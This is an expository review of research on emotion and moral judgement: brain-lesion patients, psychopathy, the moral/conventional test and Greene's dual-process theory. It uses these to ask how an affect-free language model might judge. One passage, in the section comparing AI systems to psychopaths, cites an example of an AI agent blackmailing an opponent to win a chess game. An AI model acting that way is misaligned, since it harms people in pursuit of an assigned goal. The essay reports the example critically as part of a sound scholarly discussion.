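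The damage impairs more than emotion. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026) reviews evidence that patients have difficulty working out what other people are thinking and recognizing emotions in faces and voices. Someone who struggles to keep track of what the cook believed might judge the cook leniently for that reason alone.

*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) raises a problem for Greene's dual-process theory in particular. The 2007 patients' damage included an area that Greene had linked to utilitarian decisions. On that account, losing the area should have made the patients less willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

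Damage to the basolateral amygdala, part of another region often linked to emotion, has the opposite effect on dilemmas. Van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) tested people with this damage in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*. Utrecht University's *People with damage to small area of the brain lack willingness to sacrifice others* puts the number of patients at five. Healthy people often sacrificed one person to save many, but the patients refused even when thousands would die as a result. The researchers conclude that the basolateral amygdala helps people judge an action by working out its consequences. So damage to a brain region involved in emotion does not reliably make people more utilitarian, and the effect depends on the region's function.

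### Combining values, regulating emotion or imagining outcomes

Researchers disagree about what the vmPFC contributes to moral judgement. Shenhav and Greene proposed in 2014 that it combines different kinds of value into one overall assessment. *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* (Hu and Jiang, 2014) describes Shenhav and Greene's experiment, in which participants considered dilemmas and judged how unpleasant each option felt, how much good it would do, or how acceptable it was all things considered. The vmPFC was most active during the overall judgement. Other imaging work links the region to the value people place on norms. For example, *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023) reports activity there when people receive a fair share of money or punish someone who has broken a norm.

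Hu and Jiang object that if the vmPFC only combined signals, damage to it should let the amygdala's aversion to harm affect the decision directly, and patients would refuse more sacrifices. They assume that the aversion can affect the decision without going through the vmPFC. If it can't, the damage would stop it from affecting the decision, and patients would accept more sacrifices, as they do.

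They propose that the vmPFC regulates emotion. On this view, it first appraises an option against a general principle, such as a rule against killing innocent people, and works with the amygdala to produce an aversion. It then reappraises the option in light of the circumstances, which can weaken the aversion. Without a working vmPFC, the thought of killing someone produces no proper aversion, and the person decides by the number of lives saved. In the ultimatum game, a stingy offer produces anger without the vmPFC's help, and the patient can't reappraise the offer as free money. This explains both results. It also makes the aversion depend on a principle that the person has already applied, so a system could in theory apply the principle without producing the aversion.

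The third account gives imagination a larger role and draws on patients with damage to the hippocampus, which supports memory and the ability to picture scenes. McCormick and colleagues gave the 2007 scenarios, with small changes for British readers, to five men with hippocampal damage on both sides of the brain and 11 healthy men. On the high-conflict scenarios, the patients said yes 33.8% of the time and the healthy men 65.0%. The groups did not differ significantly on any other type of scenario.

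Afterwards, the patients with hippocampal damage said that they had gone by gut feeling and had mostly not pictured the high-conflict scenes. The healthy men described picturing them vividly, feeling how terrible it would be to kill someone, and then thinking about the lives they would save. McCormick's team suggest that imagining the outcome helps people get past their initial aversion. Patients with hippocampal damage are less able to imagine it, so they judge by the aversion. Patients with vmPFC damage also have trouble imagining scenes, but they lack the aversion, so they judge only by the number of lives saved.

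The evidence for this account is mixed. The hippocampal patients had higher skin conductance than the healthy men on every type of scenario, including non-moral ones such as steering a turnip harvester, so the moral content may not have caused their arousal. In another 2016 study, Craver and colleagues found no shift towards deontological responses in patients with less selective hippocampal damage. Those patients were asked what was morally acceptable, while McCormick's patients, like the six with vmPFC damage, were asked what they would do. The second question may provoke more emotion. People can also answer the two differently, since they can think an act right and still be unable to face doing it.

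The healthy men accepted 65.0% of the high-conflict sacrifices, close to the vmPFC patients' 70.5% and almost double the rate that the odds ratio implies for healthy people in the 2007 experiment. The patients would have looked nearly normal if the 2007 experiment had used this comparison group. Both healthy groups were small, with 11 and 12 people, and they came from different countries and decades.

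In a group of six patients, one person switching every answer from no to yes would raise the average by 17 percentage points. Small groups are hard to avoid because damage confined to one region on both sides of the brain is rare. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018) point out in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* that even a confined lesion in the vmPFC or hippocampus probably disrupts the connections between them. The vmPFC result is unlikely to be a fluke, since separate groups in Iowa and Italy showed an effect in the same direction, but its size and cause are much less certain.

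### Dementia and alexithymia

Researchers can study larger groups of patients with some conditions, but the damage is less precise. The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes and often reduces empathy. Patients give more utilitarian responses to personal dilemmas. *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (2017) links these responses to a loss of grey matter in the vmPFC, even though the worst damage in its sample was mostly elsewhere. In *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* (2025), dementia patients who were less averse to harming others had thinner cortex in and around the right vmPFC.

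*Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (2023) questions whether "utilitarian" is the right word for these patients. Utilitarianism asks for concern for everyone affected, so it would be odd if people became more utilitarian by losing concern for others. *When Do Korsakoff Patients Justify Immoral Behaviors?* (2023) uses the word even more loosely. It attributes a "utilitarian bias" to people with a severe memory disorder because they judged the acts in moral dilemmas less wrong and were more willing to carry out the acts in everyday dilemmas, but both findings could simply reflect leniency.

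Alexithymia is a personality trait that makes it hard to identify and describe one's own feelings, and it may also involve feeling less. Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, surveyed 331 Italian speakers online. Those who scored higher on alexithymia rated pushing the stranger off the footbridge as more appropriate, and their lower concern for other people statistically accounted for the link. The study is much larger than any of the lesion studies, but it is correlational and relied on self-reports of feelings from people who have trouble describing them.

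If bodily signals drive these choices, people who sense their bodies more accurately might choose differently. *Interoceptive Accuracy Did Not Affect Moral Decision-Making* (2022) reports no such effect, although accuracy did affect how much people regretted their choices. This is only weak evidence against Damasio's hypothesis, because a somatic marker can influence a choice without the person noticing it.

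### Damage in adulthood and in childhood

The patients in the 2007 experiment had working emotions until adulthood, so they could have used them to learn which acts are wrong and kept that knowledge after the damage. Their results therefore bear on whether people need emotion to apply moral distinctions. Researchers have to study damage that occurs early in life to find out whether people need emotion to learn those distinctions.

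Young brains seem to recover less well than older ones from injury to the vmPFC, although they often recover better from injury in general. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two patients, first reported by Anderson and colleagues, who injured the region before age ten. At 20 and 23, they lacked empathy and behaved amorally. The same review cites evidence that earlier brain damage tends to have milder effects on thinking in general but worse effects on social and moral reasoning.

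In 2014, Taber-Thomas and colleagues directly compared patients whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged before age 18 with patients whose damage occurred in adulthood. They used simple scenarios in which breaking a rule or hurting someone would benefit the person answering. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* gives the example of lying on a tax return to save money for a struggling family. Patients with early damage were more likely than the comparison groups to endorse such acts, while patients with adult damage rejected them at normal rates. The early damage seems to have prevented patients from acquiring moral distinctions that the later damage left intact.

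This fits the idea that emotion helps people learn right from wrong. A child who feels bad when another child cries has a reason to notice what caused the crying. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* describes a similar possibility, in which the vmPFC helps people learn the emotional tone of different situations, and people who damage it as adults can still draw on what they have learned. But it also offers another explanation, that other brain areas may need signals from the vmPFC to develop normally. Early damage would then disrupt much more than emotion, and this wider disruption could cause a failure to learn moral distinctions.

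### What the patients predict for a system without affect

Evidence from patients whose brain damage occurred in adulthood suggests that an affect-free system with ordinary moral knowledge would reject cruel acts that serve only convenience or self-interest, as most people do. But it would accept more sacrifices in high-conflict dilemmas than people do, and would judge failed attempts to harm too leniently. Evidence from patients with childhood damage suggests that a system that never had affect would not acquire this moral knowledge at all, and would approve of selfish wrongs that almost everyone rejects.

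If a language model has never had affect, it resembles the patients whose brains were damaged in childhood in that respect. Those patients grew up among people who told them what was right and wrong, but this did not make up for the damage, perhaps partly because disapproval did not bother them enough for them to learn from it. Training corrects a model's predictions whether or not anything bothers it, so a model could learn distinctions that a child without the relevant emotions would ignore. A person can also gain from cheating on taxes, or easily imagine gaining, whereas a model that answers a question about taxes gains nothing either way. This difference would shrink if the model were acting as an agent and cheating would help it finish its task.

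The adult patients are an imperfect guide for a different reason. Their brains developed with an emotional signal, then lost it along with other abilities. A language model has had no such loss, and the text it learned from includes people's judgements about smothering babies and failed attempts to poison someone. It could therefore give typical answers in the cases where the patients do not.

Unusual answers would also be hard to interpret. A model that accepted two thirds of the high-conflict sacrifices would look abnormal compared with the healthy group of 2007 but typical compared with the healthy men of 2016. A high rate of utilitarian responses could also come from post-training that rewards explicitly weighing harms against benefits. It would be more informative if a model rejected selfish cruelty at a normal rate, accepted sacrifice more often, and judged failed attempts leniently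 despite correctly stating what each person had intended, especially if this whole pattern appeared in unfamiliar cases.

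## Psychopathy and whether moral judgement requires emotion

People with psychopathy provide a different test from patients with brain injuries, because many seem to have had weak emotional responses since childhood. Psychopathy is a personality condition that involves callousness, manipulation, shallow emotion and often a long record of antisocial behaviour. Psychologists usually diagnose it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which rates 20 traits such as lack of remorse and pathological lying. The maximum score is 40, and the usual threshold is 30.

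The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern diagnosis, compared psychopaths to colour-blind people. He thought they could repeat the words for moral values without perceiving what the words referred to. The comparison combines an empirical claim, that psychopaths sort right from wrong abnormally, with a conceptual claim, that even a correct answer from a psychopath would not be a real moral judgement. Experiments can test the first claim, but the second depends on what a moral judgement is, which philosophers disagree about.

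### Sentimentalists and rationalists on a judge who feels nothing

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that someone could examine every fact about a wilful murder and not find its wrongness until they turned to the disapproval they felt. He also held that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. On this view, a being without feelings could not condemn the murder, even if it knew everything about it, including that people condemn it.

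The philosopher Jesse Prinz defends a modern version of this view, as Larsen (2020) explains in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?* According to Prinz, to believe that murder is wrong is to be disposed to feel disapproval of it. People can express the belief calmly, but anyone who witnessed a murder and felt nothing would not have held it. Prinz imagines Mary, who grows up alone without moral feelings and then studies the classics of moral philosophy in isolation. She learns that killing someone for no reason violates moral duties, but Prinz thinks she doesn't believe it is wrong until doing it would disturb her. A language model is trained on much that Mary does not read, including people's accounts of their own anger and guilt. Prinz's argument would still apply to it, because more reading would not give Mary the feelings she lacks.

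Shaun Nichols, in *Norms with Feeling* (2002), divides ordinary moral judgement into a set of rules and an emotional response to some of the acts they forbid. On this account, a being without feelings could know that a school forbids both hitting and talking out of turn, but it would lack the response that makes the rule against hitting seem binding even if the teacher allowed it.

Rationalists start from a different case. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a man so weighed down by his own grief that he no longer feels sympathy for anyone, but still helps people in need out of duty. Kant thought this help had genuine moral worth. He allowed that moral agents feel respect for the moral law, but he thought reason produces this feeling, so moral judgement does not come from it.

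Jeanette Kennett has developed Kant's view, arguing that moral agents are people who care about acting on good reasons. Joshua May, in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), argues that people reach moral verdicts mainly by inference, often unconsciously, from facts such as who was harmed and what the agent intended. On May's account, a being that felt nothing could make moral judgements if it drew the right inferences. But repeating verdicts it had heard would not be enough, so rationalists would not automatically accept a machine's correct answers as judgements.

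### The moral/conventional distinction

Psychologists needed a test that did more than ask whether an act was wrong, since almost anyone can answer that. They found one in research on children by Elliot Turiel and colleagues. The researchers describe a breach of a rule, such as hitting another child or talking without raising a hand, and ask questions like these:

1. Is it wrong, and how seriously?
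2. Would it be all right if the teacher allowed it?
3. Would it be all right in a place that had no rule against it?
4. Why is it wrong?

Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, notes that children reliably draw the moral/conventional distinction from the age of three. A child draws it by judging, for example, that a teacher's permission makes it acceptable to talk but not to hit. Children typically explain moral wrongs by the harm to the victim, and conventional ones by the rule.

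The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits into his own glass of water before drinking from it. Many said this harmless act would be wrong even if the host allowed it, and people who were more easily disgusted were more likely to say so. In 2007, Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues found the reverse for some harmful acts. Many adults thought, for instance, that it had been acceptable to whip a disobedient sailor centuries ago, when custom allowed it. An unexpected answer to one scenario is therefore weak evidence of a moral deficit.

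The psychologist James Blair saw that the test could be used on psychopaths. He proposed that most children find other people's distress unpleasant and come to associate that feeling with acts that cause distress. Children who lacked this response would learn the rule against hitting in the same way as the rule against talking in class, and as adults they should treat both as conventions.

### Blair's finding and the attempts to repeat it

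In 1995, Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten other offenders and reported that the psychopaths were significantly worse at distinguishing moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs, the opposite of the error Blair had predicted, and tended to say that none of the listed acts would be acceptable even with permission. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, points out that only six of the ten psychopaths failed to draw the distinction normally. The psychopaths were detained in a treatment facility, so they had reason to present themselves as especially moral.

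The finding became famous anyway. Larsen counted 1,723 Google Scholar citations of the 1995 paper by May 2019. Two follow-up studies, in adults and children, did not fully replicate the result and had 346 and 163 citations.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tested a much larger group of 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison. Participants had to choose between moral and conventional wrongs, which made it harder to look virtuous by condemning everything. Total psychopathy score did not predict performance, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

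Two details weaken this finding as evidence that emotion doesn't matter. First, the forced choice may have made the task easier by telling people that there is a distinction to find, an objection Levy discusses. Second, people who scored higher on the component of psychopathy that covers shallow emotion tended to perform worse. The total score combines that component with others, such as impulsivity and criminal record, so it could hide a modest effect of weak emotion.

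Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, used sacrificial dilemmas instead. They gave 21 of the scenarios used with the brain-damaged patients to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. Seven scenarios were impersonal, such as the switch case, and 14 were personal, such as the footbridge case. All three groups accepted the harm more often in the impersonal scenarios, and they did not differ significantly from each other on either type.

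A group of 14 psychopaths is too small to rule out a difference that matters. Their average acceptance was higher than the other groups' on eight of the eleven personal scenarios that involved harming someone to benefit others, and by 20 to 40 percentage points on four of those eight. The researchers also set their threshold for psychopathy at 26 instead of 30, and the group's average score was only 27. The data are compatible with either no difference or a smaller version of the shift seen in patients with vmPFC damage.

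Later reviews, which draw on more data, have left little support for the claim that psychopaths cannot tell right from wrong. Larsen cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies with 4,376 participants, which found that any differences in psychopathic people's moral judgements were subtle and not robust. Sackris cites a systematic review of 25 years of research that reached a similar conclusion, and writes that every attempt to replicate Blair's 1995 result has failed. However, one of the attempts Sackris counts, by Cima and colleagues, did not use the moral/conventional task.

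Some studies still find differences in moral judgement. Sackris describes a 2016 experiment by Fede and colleagues in which psychopaths were more likely than others to rate words for wrongful acts as "not wrong". *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles and so are poorly suited to detecting a deficit in judgements about causing distress. It reports that psychopathic traits in community samples affected some judgements about harming others.

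### Weaker feeling and weaker concern

Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) describe the same apparent gap between normal moral knowledge and abnormally immoral behaviour. If this is right, psychopathy leaves moral judgement mostly intact but impairs the concern that usually leads people to act on it.

Cima and colleagues, though, measured cortisol, a stress hormone, rather than measuring concern directly. A stressful task raised cortisol in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths. That suggests a dulled reaction to their own stress, which is different from indifference to a victim. The psychopaths' crimes are not evidence that psychopathy removes concern either, because the non-psychopathic offenders had also committed murders and sexual offences. More relevant evidence comes from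 a 1997 study by Blair and colleagues, in which eighteen psychopathic men showed weaker skin responses than other men to pictures of crying faces, but normal responses to threatening pictures such as a snake or a shark's open mouth.

Psychopathy may also partly impair moral judgement itself. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that the four components of psychopathy on the diagnostic checklist related to moral decisions in contrasting ways, which could explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some people what they found acceptable and others what society would accept. The link between psychopathy and dilemma responses reflected differences in both personal standards and understanding of society's standards. Psychopathy may therefore affect moral knowledge to some degree, even if it affects concern more.

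Sentimentalists can accept most of these results. Larsen argues that researchers have tested the wrong prediction, because psychopaths' feelings are weaker than other people's but not absent. Someone who felt only faint disapproval of bullying and murder could still call both wrong and rank them correctly. Larsen predicts that such a person would think fewer wrongs serious enough to forbid by law.

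The prediction is hard to test. If a psychopath's feelings are weaker by the same proportion for every wrong, the ranking stays normal and a rating scale may not reveal the difference. The account also makes sentimentalism harder to refute, since the theory now predicts normal verdicts. Sackris further objects that, on some theories, people use their feelings to make all sorts of decisions, so generally dull feelings should also make it hard for psychopaths to choose food or clothes.

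Psychopaths are not affect-free. Cima and colleagues wrote that their results force a rejection of the strong hypothesis that emotion is causally necessary for judging moral dilemmas. But they acknowledged that the psychopaths they studied might have kept enough emotion, or the right kind, to judge normally. Studies of psychopathy therefore cannot show what someone with no affect would do. They do show that people who differ greatly in feeling and conduct can differ only slightly in their moral verdicts, so verdicts alone are not a reliable guide to either.

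### Kennett's argument from autism

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Kennett used autism to argue that moral concern does not depend on empathy. Kennett accepted the then-common view that autistic people and psychopaths both lack empathy. Yet many autistic people care a great deal about doing the right thing. Some, such as the animal scientist Temple Grandin, describe working out by explicit reasoning what others understand intuitively. If both groups lack empathy, something else must explain why only psychopaths are indifferent to morality. Kennett's explanation was that autistic people, unlike psychopaths, care about having good reasons for what they do.

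Critics reply that autistic people and psychopaths have different difficulties. Autistic people often find it hard to tell what someone else is thinking, but many are upset when they see someone suffering. Psychopaths can be skilled at reading people and still be unmoved by their distress. Blair reported in 1996 that autistic children drew the moral/conventional distinction, even those who failed tests of understanding other people's beliefs. This suggests that drawing the distinction does not require much skill at reading minds, but it offers little evidence about whether it requires feeling.

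The philosopher Victoria McGeer offers a different reply, suggesting that autistic people's moral concern often grows out of a strong emotional need for order, which makes unfairness and broken rules distressing. Kennett could answer that the distress accompanies their concern for reasons without explaining it. But someone who cares about reasons and feels distress when people ignore them isn't an example of moral concern without affect. Kennett's argument therefore refutes the claim that morality needs one particular kind of empathy, but not the broader claim that it needs some feeling.

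Neither group closely resembles a language model. A model can often describe what the people in a story think and feel, which some autistic people find hard. An affect-free model would also have less feeling than any psychopath.

### How far AI systems resemble psychopaths

Newspapers have compared AI systems to psychopaths for years. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, examines this comparison, starting with Jack Henry Abbott, a convict diagnosed with psychopathy who wrote a book of letters from prison. Abbott wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions only through words, reading and imagination. If a language model feels nothing, it would be in a similar position when it writes convincingly about remorse.

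Nerantzi says that psychopaths and AI agents both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, but can still find effective means to their ends. The comparison is with "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but lead fairly ordinary lives without the impulsiveness of many offenders. Nerantzi does not take the similarity literally, since psychopaths are conscious human beings and there isn't sufficient evidence that AI systems are conscious.

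Some of the evidence for the comparison is weak. Nerantzi cites Blair's work as showing that psychopaths treat every wrong as a breach of convention, but the psychopaths in Blair's 1995 study treated conventions as moral rules. Nerantzi does not discuss the failed replications either. Nerantzi also cites interviews in which some psychopaths explained that hitting a child was wrong because it was "not socially acceptable". A model might well give a better explanation, because it was trained on so many people's explanations.

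Psychopaths and AI agents differ most clearly in their motives. A psychopath wants things for himself, such as money, status or relief from boredom, and he can be angry or pleased with the result. The diagnostic checklist for psychopathy includes a need for stimulation and a grandiose sense of self-worth. Nerantzi calls psychopaths and AI agents "rational calculators of their own interest", but also says that people assign AI agents their goals. In one of Nerantzi's examples, an agent blackmails an opponent to win a game of chess. That agent is dangerous because it pursues its assigned goal without regard for the victim, even if it wants nothing for itself.

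Models also differ from psychopaths in that developers can train them directly on what to approve and refuse. But training a model to give the right verdicts does not guarantee that it will act on them. Anyone who would not trust a psychopath with their savings just because he answered a moral questionnaire correctly has the same reason to be cautious about a model.

Many scholars deny that AI systems could be criminally responsible, partly because these systems lack moral emotions. Nerantzi observes that courts hold psychopaths responsible despite a similar deficit. Anyone who treats the lack of moral emotions as decisive for machines therefore has a reason to excuse psychopaths too. To treat the two differently, they would have to appeal to something else, such as consciousness or the capacity to suffer.

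### Whether a matching verdict is a moral judgement

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an important kind of moral agency does not require sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They use John Rawls's account of persons as citizens with two moral powers: a sense of justice, and the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of their own good. They do not think that current AI systems have these powers, but argue that a future system could have them without feeling anything.

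A sense of justice includes understanding principles of justice and applying them to cases, neither of which seems to require experience. It also includes acting from those principles, not merely in accordance with them. A trader who is honest only while inspectors are watching acts in accordance with a principle of honesty, but not from it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that Rawls draws this contrast because citizens who comply for strategic reasons may stop when compliance no longer benefits them. Reliable commitment is what matters, and a machine's commitment could be reliable too. Researchers could test this by checking whether the system stands by the same principles in both the majority and the minority of a simulated democracy.

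The conception of the good looks like a harder case, because it is unclear how anything could go well or badly for a system without feelings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give the example of an artist who is devoted to the work and indifferent to being happy, and Rawls would have to allow that this artist has a conception of the good. They also note that several leading theories of welfare count achievements or satisfied desires as good for someone even without pleasure. A political account meant to be acceptable to people with different philosophies cannot simply assume those theories are wrong.

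The strongest reply comes from the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues, as Nerantzi reports, that AI systems cannot respond to moral reasons because they cannot feel what it is to be harmed. Behaving reliably is not enough. Some table saws stop the blade the moment it touches skin, and would do so even if stopping cost their owner money, but nobody thinks the saw is responding to a moral reason. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could answer that a saw cannot understand a principle or apply it to a new case, as their imagined system could. On Véliz's view, even a system with those abilities would not grasp why harm matters.

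One response is that people condemn harms they have never felt. A person born unable to feel physical pain can know that beating someone is wrong. But that person has probably felt fear or grief, so the example shows only that people can understand a harm without having felt that particular harm. It remains in dispute whether they could understand it without ever having felt anything bad. Human examples cannot settle this, because everyone who makes moral judgements has felt something.

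Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could be right about political standing even if Véliz is right about moral understanding. They rely on Rawls's account because it doesn't depend on a particular theory of how minds work. Prinz could accept that a system with both of Rawls's moral powers should count as a citizen and still deny that it believes murder is wrong.

The empirical question is easier to study. If a model classifies hitting as wrong even when the teacher allows it, but talking out of turn as acceptable with the teacher's permission, it has matched the human pattern on those two cases. A rationalist would want to know whether the model responded to the harm or only to familiar words. Researchers can investigate this by changing the facts, for example by describing a school where children hit each other with foam bats in a game they all enjoy. A sentimentalist like Prinz would also need to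 know whether the model feels disapproval, which no set of verdicts can establish.

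## Measuring the part emotion plays in moral dilemmas

Joshua Greene's dual-process theory is the best-known account of which moral verdicts depend on emotion. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) claims that automatic emotional responses lead people to reject harms like the push in the footbridge case, while controlled reasoning, which is slower and takes effort, leads them to accept a harm because it saves more lives.

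In the footbridge case, people's emotional response usually determines their judgement, but in the switch case it is weak, so they judge by the number of lives saved. If this is right, how often people refuse to sacrifice someone should indicate how strongly emotion affects their judgement. But people can refuse for several reasons, so psychologists have had to develop better measurements to separate them.

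### The 2001 imaging study and its response times

Greene and four co-authors first tested the theory in two experiments, with nine participants in each, by scanning people's brains while they answered 60 short dilemmas. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the action would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group and would do more than deflect an existing threat. The footbridge case and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat are personal by this definition, while the switch case and keeping the money from a lost wallet are impersonal. Other questions had no moral content, such as which of two coupons to use in a shop.

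Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the others in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus. Earlier studies had linked all three areas to emotion, but these areas also have other functions. *How does morality work in the brain?* (Pascual, Rodrigues and Gallardo-Pujol, 2013) lists personal memory and self-awareness among those of the posterior cingulate. A story about grabbing someone might activate it because readers picture themselves in the scene.

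The researchers also measured how long people took to answer. They expected approving of a personal harm to take longer because it meant answering against one's feelings, much as people are slower to say "green" when the word "red" is printed in green ink. Approvals of personal harms did take longer than rejections, and the researchers found no such difference for the other dilemmas.

In 2009, McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie reanalysed the response times and found that a few badly chosen items had produced the effect. In these items, someone commits a personal harm for no good reason, and nearly everyone quickly rejects it. Suppose people take six seconds to answer a real dilemma, whichever way they decide. If half of all rejections concern a pointless killing and take two seconds each, the average rejection takes four seconds and the average approval still takes six. McGuire and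 colleagues found no difference between approval and rejection times among dilemmas with a real conflict.

Greene accepted that the original response times gave the theory no support, but pointed to better evidence. In a 2008 experiment by Greene and colleagues, people considered high-conflict dilemmas while doing a distracting task. The distraction slowed utilitarian responses but not deontological ones, as expected if only utilitarian responses need controlled reasoning. However, when there was no distraction, the people who gave the most utilitarian responses gave those responses faster than deontological ones. Greene suggested that the theory might need to allow for individual differences.

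Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, doubt that speed distinguishes the two kinds of response. They describe an experiment with a revised set of dilemmas, in which people answered on a scale from 1 ("I don't do it") to 7 ("I do it"). Answers near either end were quick and answers near the middle were slow, whether the harm was personal or impersonal. People may therefore answer slowly because they find a case difficult, whatever they decide.

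Another group rated how aroused they felt while reading the same dilemmas. Personal and impersonal dilemmas were equally arousing overall, contrary to what Greene's theory would suggest. But the more arousing a dilemma was, the more strongly people rejected the harm. This supports a link between emotion and rejecting harm, although the same feature, such as the harm being avoidable, could make a dilemma both more upsetting and harder to justify.

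Emotion can also make people more willing to accept harm. Christensen and Gomila cite a 2012 experiment by Ugazio and colleagues in which disgust made people refuse more harms and anger made them accept more. Greene cites a 2006 study in which a positive mood increased utilitarian responses. Results from negative moods are harder to interpret. *The Causal Role of Right Frontopolar Cortex in Moral Judgment* (Ziaei, Togha and colleagues, 2019) reports more utilitarian responses after unpleasant pictures than after neutral ones. But its ten healthy participants accepted 42% of personal harms after the unpleasant pictures and 45% before seeing any pictures, so the difference seems to come from a drop after the neutral pictures. All these studies induced incidental emotion, so they do not refute Greene's theory, which concerns integral emotion, but they do show that more emotional responses are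 not necessarily more deontological.

### Personal force and intention

Greene's theory holds that something about pushing a person provokes emotion, but it does not specify what. The personal/impersonal division was a first guess at what that was. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) tested a narrower candidate, personal force. An agent applies personal force when the force that strikes the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. Shoving someone with a pole counts, but shooting someone does not, because an explosion propels the bullet.

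Participants read one of four versions of the footbridge case and rated how acceptable the sacrifice was. In the four versions, a man pushes the victim with his hands, pushes him with a pole, or drops him through a trapdoor using either a nearby or a distant switch. Using hands instead of a pole made no significant difference, so physical contact did not seem to matter. The distance of the switch did not seem to matter either. But people rated pushing with the pole as less acceptable than using the nearby switch.

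Responses to a case about an overloaded speedboat followed the same pattern. Removing one passenger, who would drown, would let the boat reach five drowning swimmers. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), the average rating was 2.28 for pushing the passenger out by hand, 2.33 for pushing with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that the passenger fell off the back.

In all these cases, the agent harms the victim as a means of saving the others. The researchers also tested harm as a side effect. In one pair of cases, Joe must run along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch in time, and another man is in the way. Joe either collides with him while running and knocks him off, or deliberately pushes him aside. The man dies in both versions, but people rated the push as less acceptable than the collision, which they rated about as acceptable as diverting the trolley without touching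 anyone.

Greene and colleagues found a similar pattern when they regrouped earlier ratings of 19 dilemmas. Higher numbers mean that people found the harm more permissible:

| | Harm is a means | Harm is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |

Personal force lowered the ratings when the harm was a means, but not when it was a side effect. Without personal force, harm as a means still got lower ratings than harm as a side effect, though the difference was smaller. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the work in 45 countries and found the effect of personal force in every cultural cluster. The effect again depended on intention in Western countries, but the evidence from the Eastern and Southern clusters was inconclusive.

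Cushman and Greene (2011) report that people's intuitions respond to direct physical force even though people tend to regard it as morally irrelevant. A system that applied only the principles people endorse would therefore not reproduce this effect, so dilemmas that vary physical force are useful for testing a language model.

Passing that item would not be evidence of affect, because the 2009 experiments recorded only ratings, not emotion. Some refusals may come from doubts about the story. Participants who thought that Joe's plan would turn out worse in real life also rated it as less acceptable. The researchers adjusted for these expectations and still found an effect of personal force, but most dilemma studies do not make this adjustment.

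### How actions and outcomes acquire value

Cushman (2013) argued that emotion and reason are the wrong labels for the two processes. Knowing that five is more than one does not by itself make anyone want to save the five, so a utilitarian response also needs motivation. An aversion to pushing also requires processing information, because the mind has to distinguish pushing from flicking a switch. Cushman proposed instead that one process assigns value to types of action and the other to expected outcomes.

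The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. A "model-free" program stores a value for each action in each situation and updates it after every attempt:

new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

Suppose a child begins with a value of 0 for pushing people, every push ends in tears and a scolding worth −10, and the learning rate is 0.2. The value falls to −2 after one push, −3.6 after two and about −4.9 after three. This number reflects how pushing has turned out, but contains no information about why. A "model-based" program instead represents what leads to what, works through the possible results of each action, and picks the action with the best expected outcome.

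In the footbridge case, the two methods give different answers. Planning favours the push because one death is better than five, but the stored value of pushing is strongly negative. Flicking a switch has not acquired a negative value, so in the switch case nothing counts against the plan. Cushman cites evidence that people can also learn the value of actions by watching others or being told what happens, so they need not have pushed anyone off a bridge to acquire the aversion.

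Stored values can outlast the outcomes that produced them. A rat trained to press a lever for food will sometimes keep pressing it when it is too full to eat. In 2012, Cushman and colleagues found something comparable in people. They asked volunteers to perform harmless imitations of violence, such as firing a fake gun at someone. Although the volunteers knew that nobody would be hurt, their blood vessels constricted, which is a sign of aversion. They reacted less when they watched someone else do the same thing. If they had been reacting to an imagined injury, watching should have affected them just as much.

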